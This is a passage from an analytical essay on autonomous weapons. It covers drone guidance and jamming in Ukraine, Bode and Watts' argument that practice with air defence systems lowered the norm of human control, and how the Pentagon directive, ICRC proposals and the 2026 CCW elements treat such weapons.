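Ukrainian officials expected drones to become more autonomous. In January 2023 the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called drones that attack without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said that Ukraine had not yet let drones attack this way, but pointed to the need to process information and decide at machine speed.

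### How jamming moves the decision

Jamming gave both sides a more immediate reason to change their drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) describes how an army unit outside Kyiv uses radio signals to jam Russian drones. Some drones carry on when they lose their signal, while others return to the last place where reception was good. By switching its jammer on and off, the unit can keep a returning drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

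An attacker who loses many drones this way can program them to do something more useful when the signal fails. Journalists and officials often call all such programs autonomous guidance, but the differences between them greatly affect human control.

| Software | What the drone does without a signal | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based navigation | compares the ground with stored pictures to find its way | planners, before launch |
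| Terminal guidance | keeps following an object and steers into it | the operator, during the flight |
| Target search | looks for an object that fits its target profile and attacks it | the software, within limits that people set |

Terminal guidance is the easiest of the three to reconcile with human control, because the pilot still marks the target on video and the software only finishes the attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that let drones follow a target through jamming. Ukraine therefore adopted this kind of software in large numbers well before target search appeared regularly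 in reports from the front.

Commanders have reason to want automated guidance in the last seconds of an attack, since it can let the same number of drones and pilots destroy several times as many targets. The pilot can no longer call off the attack in those seconds, but jamming might have prevented this anyway.

Jamming may also cut the link before the operator has seen anything worth attacking, a problem that software can solve by searching for targets itself. ARI considers broken links the strongest military argument for removing people from the decision, but points out that errors are most dangerous when the link is broken, because nobody can recall the drone. An enemy who knows what the software looks for can also try to deceive it.

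Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. Since 2024 both sides have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Radio interference cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it does not work for drones flying hundreds of kilometres to a city.

### Kyiv in late 2026

The long-range drones that Russia sends against Kyiv, mostly Russian versions of the Iranian Shahed called Gerans, show how the competition between jamming and guidance develops. The original design flies to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation, but versions that search for a target are much closer to loitering munitions.

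Ukraine first jammed satellite navigation. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, estimated that this pushed about 40 per cent of the drones attacking Kyiv in early autumn off course (Dima, 2026, *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești*, relaying the Spanish news agency EFE). Russia responded with radio links that let operators steer drones to their targets in real time, and in October its attacks on bridges and depots became more effective. At this stage jamming had increased the human role, because operators were steering the drones instead of relying on preset coordinates.

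Ukraine then jammed the radio links as well. Some affected drones kept flying over Kyiv and the surrounding area with no way to determine their direction. Russia's remaining option was guidance that needed no outside signal. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported in October that some Gerans could navigate using stored images of the terrain. Such a drone may still be flying to a point that planners chose.

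Other drones appear to carry software that recognises targets. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* (2026) reported that Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said the jet-powered Geran-4 had machine vision that could identify and follow objects. In late September a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. If the locomotive was moving, fixed coordinates would not have been enough to hit it, but either software or an operator with a video link could have tracked it. Cherevashenko acknowledged that it was hard to judge how much Russia was using AI.

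On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight. Ukraine's air force counted 35 jet-powered drones between 7:00 and 18:30, almost all heading for the capital, according to UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old* (Heins, 2026) reported that night that the attack had killed 10 people and injured 59. One drone hit a car park beside the National Opera and damaged the German embassy opposite.

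Beskrestnov wrote that day that Ukraine had blocked drones relying on satellite navigation or radio control, so Russia was now hitting Kyiv practically "at random" with autonomous guidance. UNITED24 Media, which Ukraine's government backs, carried his statement in *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. He also told the Financial Times that a jammed drone's standard program keeps it searching for a target "while it has fuel", and that another program makes it strike anywhere. The Ukrainian site vlasti.net summarised that report in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026).

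If he is right, this is severe operational unpredictability. The people who launch the drone know that it will probably explode somewhere in a city of about three million, but not where. The software chooses an object under the standard program, but under the other program the drone strikes at random without a chosen target, which requires no AI.

No one can confirm his explanation from the explosions alone. A drone that lands beside an opera house may have selected a target there, missed a planned target nearby, drifted off course because of jamming, or fallen after air defences hit it. The air force reported both direct hits and crashes of intercepted drones in the city that day. Beskrestnov probably knows more than most people about what captured drones contain, but he also had to explain why the defences he advises on had not stopped these drones.

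Independent analysts support part of his account. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC that Russia was using AI-equipped Gerans against Kyiv and smaller Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia. He said that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He expected Russia to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI into them. Kryzhanivska wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts she cited thought that Russia was flying by day, despite the disadvantages, to train and calibrate its autonomous systems.

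This evidence is considerably better than the evidence for Libya. Several informed people say that Russia is using drones with target recognition against cities, and their accounts fit the sequence of jamming and countermeasures. But no public record, such as a drone's log or mission settings, shows that software selected a particular building or vehicle on 2 December. After the Geneva conference in November, the Turkish broadcaster A News said more generally that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in an individual attack.

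### Which harms come from autonomy

Bode and Watts have three concerns about loitering munitions: uncertainty about when and where force is used, their use against people and in populated areas, and wide-area effects. A useful test for each concern is whether the same harm would have occurred if a pilot had been watching the video and choosing the target.

Bode and Watts's concern about time and place passes this test for munitions that search by themselves. A pilot could check whether a truck was civilian, whereas the software attacks whatever fits its target profile. The concern is weak for a munition like the Switchblade, whose operator may not know the target at launch but must select it before the attack. Terminal guidance falls in between, because a person knows the target and the approximate time but cannot react if a child runs into the street after the link has failed. Bode and Watts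 also worry that operators close to the fighting will be too rushed to question what they see, though they acknowledge that this applies to other weapons too.

Attacks on people in towns often result from human decisions rather than autonomy. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity in the Kherson region by hunting civilians with small drones. Human control over the choice of target did not protect those civilians, because the pilots could see them on live video and intended to hit them. The KUB that fell on Podil was dangerous because someone had sent a fragmentation warhead into a city centre.

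When a munition selects its own targets, its software can mistake a civilian for a soldier without anyone intending it, and one commander can launch many such munitions without having a pilot for each. Autonomy also makes intent harder to prove. A pilot who follows a cyclist for two minutes on video has plainly chosen to attack a cyclist, but a commander whose drone selected the same person can blame the software. Investigators would then have to examine the commander's decision to launch the drone over a town.

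Makers and soldiers reply that better guidance reduces error. An American special forces soldier quoted by Bode and Watts called the Switchblade a good option for urban warfare because it can be very precise and avoid collateral damage. The argument has a sound basis, because a drone that loses its link and falls at random is also dangerous.

Suppose that pilots send 100 drones against targets they have chosen, and jamming cuts 80 of the links during the final dive. Without terminal guidance, 20 drones hit their targets and 80 come down somewhere else. With terminal guidance, 60 of those 80 also hit their targets, 5 switch to a different object and 15 come down elsewhere. These invented figures show why success rates alone cannot settle the argument. Terminal guidance cuts the number of misses from 80 to 20, but it also causes 5 attacks on objects that nobody chose. Those 5 attacks may matter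 more over empty fields, where most of the original 80 misses would have harmed no one. Over a town, preventing 60 misses probably matters more.

This defence is much weaker when software searches for its own targets. No person has chosen the object, so accurate steering only ensures that the drone hits whatever the software has selected, which may be the wrong car even if the drone strikes within a metre of its aim point. Lee's remark about frequent errors concerns the software's selection of targets.

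Bode and Watts use "wide area effects" to mean both that an attack could happen anywhere within a wide area and that the explosion itself affects a wide area. The first sense largely repeats their concern about time and place. The second applies to several loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, that can carry thermobaric warheads, which produce a powerful, long-lasting blast. Such a warhead does the same damage whether a pilot or a program selected the target. Bode and Watts found no sign that anyone used a thermobaric warhead on a loitering munition in Libya, although Russian state media reported their use on Lancets in Ukraine.

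An attack can also have diplomatic effects. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador after the drone damaged its embassy in Kyiv. Lee thinks the risk of hitting embassies had been deterring Moscow less in recent months, so Russian commanders may have accepted that outcome in advance. If the drone was searching for a target by itself, they could not have known whether it would end up at an embassy, an opera house or a power station.

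## Does practice make a norm? The argument and its objections

Navies have used the Phalanx gun since 1980 without any treaty on how much its operator must know or decide before it fires. Bode and Watts believe that decades of using such weapons have set a standard anyway. They call it an "unspoken norm", which policymakers understand but do not state. In their account, designers, commanders and crews came to regard a small human role as normal. If this is right, diplomats discussing human control in Geneva have to deal with a low standard that already exists.

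### Two ways a norm can arise

A norm is a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Scholars of international relations have mostly studied norms that people argue for in public. Campaigners or governments propose a standard, persuade others and may eventually get it into a treaty. A well-known example is Nina Tannenwald's work on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. She defined a norm as "a shared expectation about behavior, a standard of right or wrong".

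Bode and the political scientist Hendrik Huelss thought this left out what people do before any debate begins. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they argued that norms also emerge from practices, meaning patterned ways of designing, testing, training for and using a weapon. They distinguished fundamental norms, such as human rights and the legal limits on force, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation. For an armed force, these include efficiency, obedience to orders and defeating the enemy. They wrote that a practice turns into a procedural norm "when becoming widespread". Outsiders seldom argue about procedural norms, and Bode and Huelss thought this might make them more powerful.

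The two kinds of norm can conflict. The public may expect a person to judge each attack, while a ship's crew learns that it must fire before the missile arrives. Bode and Huelss think what people first value as useful can later come to seem right. Once one state gains an advantage this way, others feel pressure to copy it.

Bode and Huelss's main example was the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. The legality of these strikes was disputed, but repetition made them ordinary, and 75 per cent of American voters approved of them in a 2013 poll. Bode and Huelss accepted that this fell far short of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states. Customary law needs dense and consistent behaviour by states and a belief that the law requires or allows it, while a norm in their sense needs much less.

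Bode and Huelss's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* (2024) separates normality (what is typical) from normativity (what is right). It argues that typical behaviour can shape ideas of what is right, often out of public view, although people usually assume that those ideas come first and behaviour follows. For example, a designer who broadens a weapon's target profile so that fewer real targets escape also accepts more false matches. Nobody debates that error rate in public, but every crew that uses the weapon has to work with it. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles fit this description, as they were so broad that a friendly Tornado met them in 2003.

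### The argument in five premises

Written out step by step, the argument about air defence systems and loitering munitions runs as follows:

1. In specific decisions to attack, operators often lack the time or understanding to judge the target.
2. This is widespread and follows a pattern.
3. The people involved treat it as acceptable.
4. What people treat as acceptable in this way is a norm.
5. That norm weakens the stricter standard of human control that many states want to negotiate.

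The conclusion needs all five. Someone could agree that operators have too little time, for instance, and still deny that anyone approves of it.

Bode's wording has become more cautious. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), she extended the argument to software that helps staff choose targets and wrote that the norm "appears to accept" a reduced form of control. She also called the norm unintentional, because it grew out of small steps that various states took over decades.

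### What failures can show about ordinary decisions

The first premise depends heavily on cases that went wrong. Bode notes that her analysis of air defence rests on the loss of three airliners and on two friendly-fire incidents. Nobody has counted the decisions in which an operator understood the situation and judged it well, so there is little evidence for the word "often".

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose crews made 1,000 decisions to attack, and five ended in disaster because the operator could not judge the target. Operators may have been unable to judge the target only 50 times, with one in ten of those attacks going wrong. Or they may have been unable to judge it 900 times, with software so reliable that only one in 180 of those attacks went wrong. A researcher who studies the five disasters would find the same thing in both cases, although operators had real control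 over most attacks in the first case and few in the second.

The evidence on technical capability has a similar weakness. Advertised response times are measured in seconds, but the crew of the Vincennes had nearly seven minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

Bode and Watts have a good reply, which is that control does not depend on the outcome. An operator who approves a hundred correct targets but could not have recognised a wrong one has contributed nothing. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode said that people comfort themselves with the idea of a human in the loop, but that this person may lack the necessary awareness in the moment. Only a record of how often operators could have caught an error would refute her, however many interceptions had succeeded.

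A missile's speed limits the operator on uneventful days too, so the premise is fairly safe for fast missiles at short range. It is weaker for distant aircraft, where a crew with good information can have time to think, and weaker still for a loitering munition whose operator watches a target on video for several minutes.

### A pattern that outsiders can only partly see

Many states operate air defence systems, but public sources rarely show how their crews use them. Practice can differ even within one country, as it did between the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis.

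Bode and Huelss acknowledge that practices of this kind leave few written traces. They suggest studying them through interviews and participant observation, in which a researcher spends time among the people being studied. They also point out that a practice can be widespread long before the public discusses it. Armies used anti-personnel mines on a large scale from the Second World War, but public debate about them began only in the 1970s.

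Design is easier to observe than use, and the designs are clearly similar. The French Crotale, the Soviet AK-630M and the American Phalanx entered service within about two years of each other, and according to Bode all three can track and target automatically. One could object that three navies facing the same missiles would build similar weapons whether or not they agreed on the crew's proper role. The similarity is therefore only weak evidence of a common standard.

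Secrecy is also a problem for the theory itself. If armed forces hide what their crews do, it is hard to see how crews in different countries could come to share an understanding of it. Arms sales and joint exercises are two likely ways. Many states have bought the Phalanx, and a navy that buys the gun presumably also receives manuals and training. Research on what American instructors taught foreign crews could show whether they passed on a standard along with the weapon, but the published argument relies mainly on the weapons themselves.

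### What people accept, and for which targets

Two public statements are more useful for the third premise than any brochure, because both express an opinion on how much human control is enough.

In his 2014 answer on the Phalanx, Lord Astor allowed software to acquire the gun's targets as long as a human authorised its fire. Bode and Watts can fairly cite this as acceptance, since he did not say what the human has to know. But he also called the gun an exception, which suggests that he thought it needed a special reason and still expected a human to acquire the target for other weapons.

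The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots provides even stronger evidence, because it had strong reason to object. In a 2020 paper, it accepted the degree of human control over the Phalanx and Iron Dome, citing their tight limits, fairly controlled surroundings, inanimate targets and human override. Its acceptance depended on these conditions, and a weapon that searched a town for people would fail most of them.

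Both statements therefore show that many people accept a small role for the operator when a weapon defends a ship or base against missiles and rockets. The argument depends on the broader premise that people accept such a small role for weapons in general, which neither statement shows.

Bode and Watts question whether operators know enough to use the override. This is a fair reply, because even critics of autonomous weapons took that knowledge for granted. "Defence against missiles" is also a less clear limit than it sounds, because the Phalanx can engage small boats and the Patriot destroyed two friendly jets while defending against missiles.

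The record on loitering munitions is clearer evidence against the premise. After the UN report on Libya, STM stopped advertising an autonomous mode for the Kargu-2, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought that governments and customers didn't mind. Most other makers also promise a human in the loop. These promises may mean little in practice, but they show that companies expect buyers or the public to disapprove of a weapon without a human in the loop. Some officials, such as Ukraine's digital minister, have been more open to such weapons.

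How armed forces respond to an accident is also evidence of what they consider acceptable. The American army changed Patriot training and the navy changed the Aegis displays, which suggests they were not content with how the crews had performed. Bode and Watts call such changes tactical, and say that nobody fundamentally reconsidered whether adding more automation was desirable. The services did treat the errors as unacceptable, but they kept the division of work that had contributed to them.

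People could accept a standard unintentionally, as Bode says they did, since they go along with many arrangements they have never thought about. But this is hard to prove. One sign would be silence where we would expect an objection, for example if an inquiry found that a crew had a minute to decide and did not ask whether that was enough. The British board on the Tornado is not an example, since it examined the software's criteria, the training and the benefit of waiting.

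### Habits and norms

Crews follow many routines that they would happily drop. If every widespread routine counts as a norm, then saying that air defence has created a norm means little more than that crews usually behave in a certain way. The political scientists Moritz Kütt and Jens Steffek, whom Bode and Huelss cite and disagree with, hold that a norm exists independently of the behaviour it guides. On that view, we need evidence of the norm besides the behaviour itself, such as criticism of people who depart from it.

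Bode and Huelss reject this separation because they think practices make norms. In 2024, however, they conceded that it is usually not feasible to tell the normal from the normative in actual cases. They also left open whether every norm involves right and wrong, and preferred a broad definition of a norm. This helps researchers notice a standard while it is still forming, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any pattern of use could count as support.

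Later scholars have moved further from treating a norm as a single, definite thing. Simon Pratt, for example, writes of "normative configurations", and Bode and Huelss note that scholars who study norms and practices together tend to prefer such terms. This looser idea suits a subject in which different services and weapons follow different rules. But it also counts against the claim that air defence has produced one emerging norm, because anyone who makes that claim must say what the norm permits and which armed forces share it.

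The Patriot case is the best reply to the charge that the theory confuses habits with norms. Under the American army's drills, a trainee who stopped to question the display would presumably have done badly. Accepting the display without question was a standard the army taught and tested, so it would count as a norm even on a strict definition, although nobody had debated it in public. However, it held in only one army, and official inquiries later criticised it.

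Practice can also favour more human control. Bode and Huelss themselves observe that armed forces are built around command and are reluctant to hand it over. The United States cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after spending heavily on them, and in 2007 the defence analyst Barry Watts described "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". The fourth premise therefore seems sound for practices that people teach, reward and enforce, but not all of them reduce the human role.

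### Whether practice has changed what states ask for

The fifth premise concerns what happens when established practice meets public debate. Bode set out four possibilities in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023), and Bode and Huelss restated them a year later:

- **Negative acknowledgement.** Negotiators draw attention to the harm a practice does, which may lead practitioners to change it.
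- **Positive acknowledgement.** Negotiators confirm that a practice is appropriate, and practitioners continue with more confidence.
- **Collision.** New rules and contrary practices exist side by side. The 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 2021 treaty prohibiting them are an example, because they support different practices.
- **Ignorance.** Negotiators do not discuss the practice, deliberately or otherwise, and it carries on.

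The early debate in Geneva looks like ignorance, since delegates talked mostly about future weapons, but some later texts look more like positive acknowledgement. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes several governments, including Norway and the Netherlands. In 2017 Norway said that "fully autonomous weapons" must be distinguished from highly automatic weapons already in use, which operate within "tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits". The Dutch definition of the same year covered only weapons whose attack a human cannot stop after launch, so it would exclude a Phalanx with an operator at the console.

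These texts are the best available evidence that existing weapons influenced negotiating positions. But without an earlier draft or position to compare them with, they do not show that Norway or the Netherlands had wanted a stricter rule and then gave it up. Governments also had a simpler motive to avoid banning weapons that protect their own ships.

Narrowing a rule is also different from weakening it. A treaty that exempted ship-defence guns could still require a great deal of human control over every other weapon. The exemption would weaken the standard only if governments extended it to other weapons, for instance by arguing that a loitering munition is as "constrained" as a Phalanx.

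Other governments took positions we would not expect if practice had been pushing every state towards a lower standard. Switzerland's definition of autonomous weapons covers weapons that even partly replace a human in tasks governed by the laws of war, so it could well cover a supervised gun. Britain dropped its very narrow definition of autonomy and in 2022 called for "context-appropriate human involvement".

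Bode and Huelss (2017) cite unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War as a case where practice undermined agreed norms about how to fight. However, a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 after half a century of heavy use, so long practice may make a strict rule harder to achieve but does not make one impossible.

A modified version of the premise is more convincing. Bode argues that governments now widely accept the principle of human control, but that it remains unclear what quality of control is required. When a ministry later decides how much control is "appropriate", it may conclude that the weapons it already owns meet the requirement. Existing practice would then weaken an agreement as officials carry it out, without any government having to change its negotiating position. This is plausible, but so far it is a prediction.

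### Air defence as a good precedent

Defenders of existing air defence can draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They can argue that what matters is whether people control the effects of an attack, which they can do before it begins. A navy decides what kinds of object its gun may fire at, and a captain decides where the ship goes and when to switch automatic mode on and off. If these limits are tight enough, the crew knows in advance roughly what the gun will hit, even if nobody has time to judge each missile. On this reading, practice has set a demanding standard, under which a weapon may fire with little supervision only if people strictly limit its targets, area and duration.

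Such limits can make a large difference. A hypothetical gun that fires at objects within 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres. If it stays in automatic mode for 20 minutes, multiplying area by time gives about 9 square-kilometre-hours in which something unforeseen could meet its criteria. A loitering munition that searches 200 square kilometres for six hours has 1,200, or about 130 times as many. The land below it may also hold far more civilians than the open sea. Someone can therefore defend the automatic gun and oppose the munition without contradiction.

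This reading explains the public statements well. Lord Astor's exception, the Campaign's conditions and Norway's "tightly constrained" limits all make existing air defence a special case. Bode and Watts mention the view only to reject it, writing that the strict limits on air defence systems "(supposedly)" amount to meaningful human control.

Their scepticism has some basis, because armed forces have not always kept to such limits. In 2003, for example, the American army used Patriot's automatic mode among friendly aircraft. Limits set in advance also cannot help with an object that nobody foresaw. And people can repeat a precedent without its conditions. A company selling a munition that picks its own targets could truthfully say that navies have relied on automatic weapons for more than forty years, without mentioning that navies use them at short range on the open sea.

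Defenders have the same gap in their evidence as Bode and Watts. They can point to long service with few known disasters, but without knowing how often crews used automatic mode, nobody can tell whether the limits worked or the weapons were mostly idle.

On present evidence, the favourable reading is the better fit for naval guns on the open sea, while Bode and Watts's reading better fits the Patriot in shared airspace. Neither reading fits loitering munitions that select their own targets, because the public record of their use is still too short and uncertain to show a settled practice.

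### Evidence that could decide between the readings

The two readings lead to different expectations about what researchers would find in military files and in conversations with crews.

| Question | If a low standard has become the norm | If strict limits are the norm | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do crews use automatic mode? | for long periods, even near airliners or friendly aircraft | briefly, under threat and in clear surroundings | mode logs, standing orders, rules of engagement |
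| How do instructors treat an operator who hesitates? | as someone who has failed the drill | as someone who may have good reason | training records, interviews with instructors |
| What did designers do about the operator's time? | reduced it without discussion | protected it wherever aircraft might be present | requirements, test reports |
| Why did a government exempt existing weapons? | to justify looser rules for new ones | to keep strict rules for everything else | drafts and instructions to diplomats |

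Files on older weapons are the most promising place to start. Papers on the Phalanx and Sea Wolf date from the 1970s and 1980s, and some may now be open to historians. A record of an official asking how much time the operator would have, and a superior answering that it did not matter, would be much stronger evidence of acceptance than the weapon's response time.

Interviews could show how crews think about control. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* applies the repertory grid, a method in which people compare examples and say in their own words how some are alike and differ from the rest. A researcher could describe three engagements to a crew: a missile that the gun destroyed automatically, an unidentified aircraft that an operator approved as a target within seconds, and a drone that someone watched on camera for a minute. Operators who grouped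 the first two because "the computer decided" would be using a different idea of control from those who grouped the last two because "a person approved it". Former crew members and diplomats may speak more freely than serving ones, though they may defend their past choices.

Simulator tests could supply the count that the first premise lacks. Instructors could insert false missile tracks among real ones, without warning, and record how often trained crews notice and how much time they need. Armed forces may already have such results. They could also publish the hours that crews spend in automatic mode and the number of engagements that operators refuse. These totals would reveal little about how the weapons work.

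## How existing and proposed rules would treat these weapons

An armed force that uses a Phalanx or a Harpy must obey the laws of war, which apply to every weapon, even if decades of practice have lowered the standard of human control. Three duties apply most directly to the attacker. Distinction requires the attacker to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking that the target is military and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be.

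These questions cannot be answered from sensor data alone, since a Harpy receives the same signal from a radar in open country as from one beside a block of flats. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, places the duty of precaution on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, so they have to know enough to make these judgements.

The treaty is less clear about when people must make these judgements. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, which Reaching Critical Will publishes for civil society, lists questions that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks in Geneva, put to delegates in 2025. One was whether people could exercise judgement indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages its target. For a short Harpy flight over empty desert, a commander can probably judge distinction and proportionality at launch. The decision to call off an attack is harder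 to make in advance because it depends on what someone learns later. The commander could argue that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that nobody can recall a munition without a data link. But the law also requires attackers to choose, where feasible, the weapon that endangers civilians less, and a commander who also has Harops could have sent one of those, which have a camera and a data link.

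These duties protect civilians and do not cover mistakes that kill an armed force's own side. The Patriot crews who destroyed two friendly jets in 2003 probably violated none of these duties, however poor the human control was. A country has to rely on its own military rules for that kind of error.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds the American armed forces. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, the first major update since 2012 (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon system counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Sari (2026) points out that the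 directive defines an operator as a person, so a human always makes this choice.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and steer the munition in the last part of its flight, as long as the operator decides what to attack. An operator who approves one suggestion after another would seem to meet this condition, although Sharkey's scale ranks approval below any level he accepts.

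The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most of them. An exemption from this review closely fits the Phalanx. It covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons select only objects, not people, as targets. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This is a significant extension, because the argument that hesitation could kill the crew does not apply when nobody is on board.

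Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design rules, several of which concern the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the state of the system, and include clear procedures for switching it on and off. A rule about clear procedures would have been useful in 2003, when a Patriot battery mistook an order to ready its launchers for permission to fire. A weapon should also finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it should stop or ask the operator. Designers must also reduce the chance of unintended engagements, including attacks on friendly forces.

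The directive sets no minimum time for the operator and does not require that anyone can see the target. The Pentagon can waive the senior review when military need is urgent, and can rewrite the directive without another country's agreement.

### Stricter proposals

In 2021, the ICRC recommended a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, area, duration and number of attacks. They could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

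In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states to include the ban on targeting people and to restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". The words "by nature" would exclude many targets. A tank is a military objective by nature because it has no civilian purpose. A house becomes a military objective only through its use, for example when soldiers fire from it, and a bridge may become one because of its location. Software may recognise a tank by its shape, but a house looks much the same whether soldiers or a family are inside. The rule would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targets whose appearance is a fairly good guide to their legal status.

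No such class of target exists among people, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains protection while still in the same uniform. A defender of these weapons could answer that some trench lines contain no civilians, and that the ICRC would let the same software attack a tank with four people inside. The tank is still the easier case, because its crew usually have to abandon it before they can surrender.

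Bode and Watts also want binding rules. In their 2023 report on loitering munitions, they asked states to keep and strengthen direct human assessment of specific targets at the time of the attack. They proposed limits on area and duration, and bans on certain target profiles, including people, and on using munitions in populated areas if they select their own targets. They also wanted governments to publish more about how operators train and what control they have. Their call to keep an existing standard is compatible with their argument that air defence has already lowered the standard if practice with loitering munitions is still better than practice with air defence. The makers' promises of a human in the loop suggest that it is, but do not prove it.

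Their most far-reaching proposal would prohibit machine learning and other unpredictable AI in the targeting functions of weapons. They argue that such software makes it harder to predict and explain decisions to use force, and to hold anyone accountable for them. The ban is simple to state and would exclude software that nobody can check line by line. But it would not have affected the Harpy or the Patriot of 2003, which both relied on fixed criteria, and it might prohibit the image trackers that keep a drone on the target its pilot chose. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a maker could add a learned model in a software update without changing how the weapon looks.

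Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the required level of human control with the weapon and its use. They propose that, by default, a person should either choose the target or pick it from a list, the two highest of Sharkey's five levels of control. States could agree on exceptions in advance. For example, an exception might allow a ship's gun to fire at missiles with its operator having only a veto. That exception would no longer apply if the crew turned the gun on small boats, whose occupants might be fishermen.

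Under this approach, a state that wants less control must justify it, whereas the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lets that state decide for itself whether less control is justified. Agreeing on the exceptions will be difficult because each government will want one for the weapons it already owns.

### The elements of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a "set of elements of an instrument", which it adopted by consensus early on 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the text as non-binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it.

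The definition is based on what a weapon can do. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention" by a person. A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding of the final version. According to the United Nations' software-generated transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" applied to the whole definition. The group had considered and rejected proposals to make the definition depend on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot exclude a gun from it merely because the gun was designed to shoot down missiles.

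He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that attacks only those targets falls outside the definition. The definition does cover a weapon that selects which targets to attack from a class that people have specified, such as a Harpy that searches for any radar on its list.

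The adopted text affirms that compliance with international law requires control and human judgement. The draft that delegates brought into the last week also set out how to provide them. Under the main points listed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, and users would limit its scale, types of target, time, area and number of engagements. Only a human could change the target or the mission, and someone would have to be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

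Delegates then weakened the draft. On the day before the adoption, In den Bosch dropped a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which they associated with treaties. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, records that Austria regretted losing the paragraph's provisions on manufacturing. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed the references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The chair said a week later that the elements still required that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances, which keeps part of the idea of predictability. But losing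 the references to design matters a good deal for human control, because most of an operator's information depends on the design of the weapon and its controls.

Delegates also argued over the change from "human control and judgement" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both nouns. Read by itself, the new phrase might allow software to provide the control. Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

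Turkey, home to the Kargu-2's maker, STM, joined the consensus but put its own interpretation on record. It said the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the elements allowed a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters a person had authorised beforehand. On this reading, a commander who approved an area and a type of target at launch might need to do nothing more, though other governments can read the same text more strictly.

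### Six weapons under four sets of rules

The table applies four sets of rules to six cases. The answers are inferences from the rules and official explanations of them, since no court or treaty body has ruled on these cases. The fourth case is the Switchblade 300 with an operator selecting each target. In the fifth, software recognises people and attacks them without human approval.

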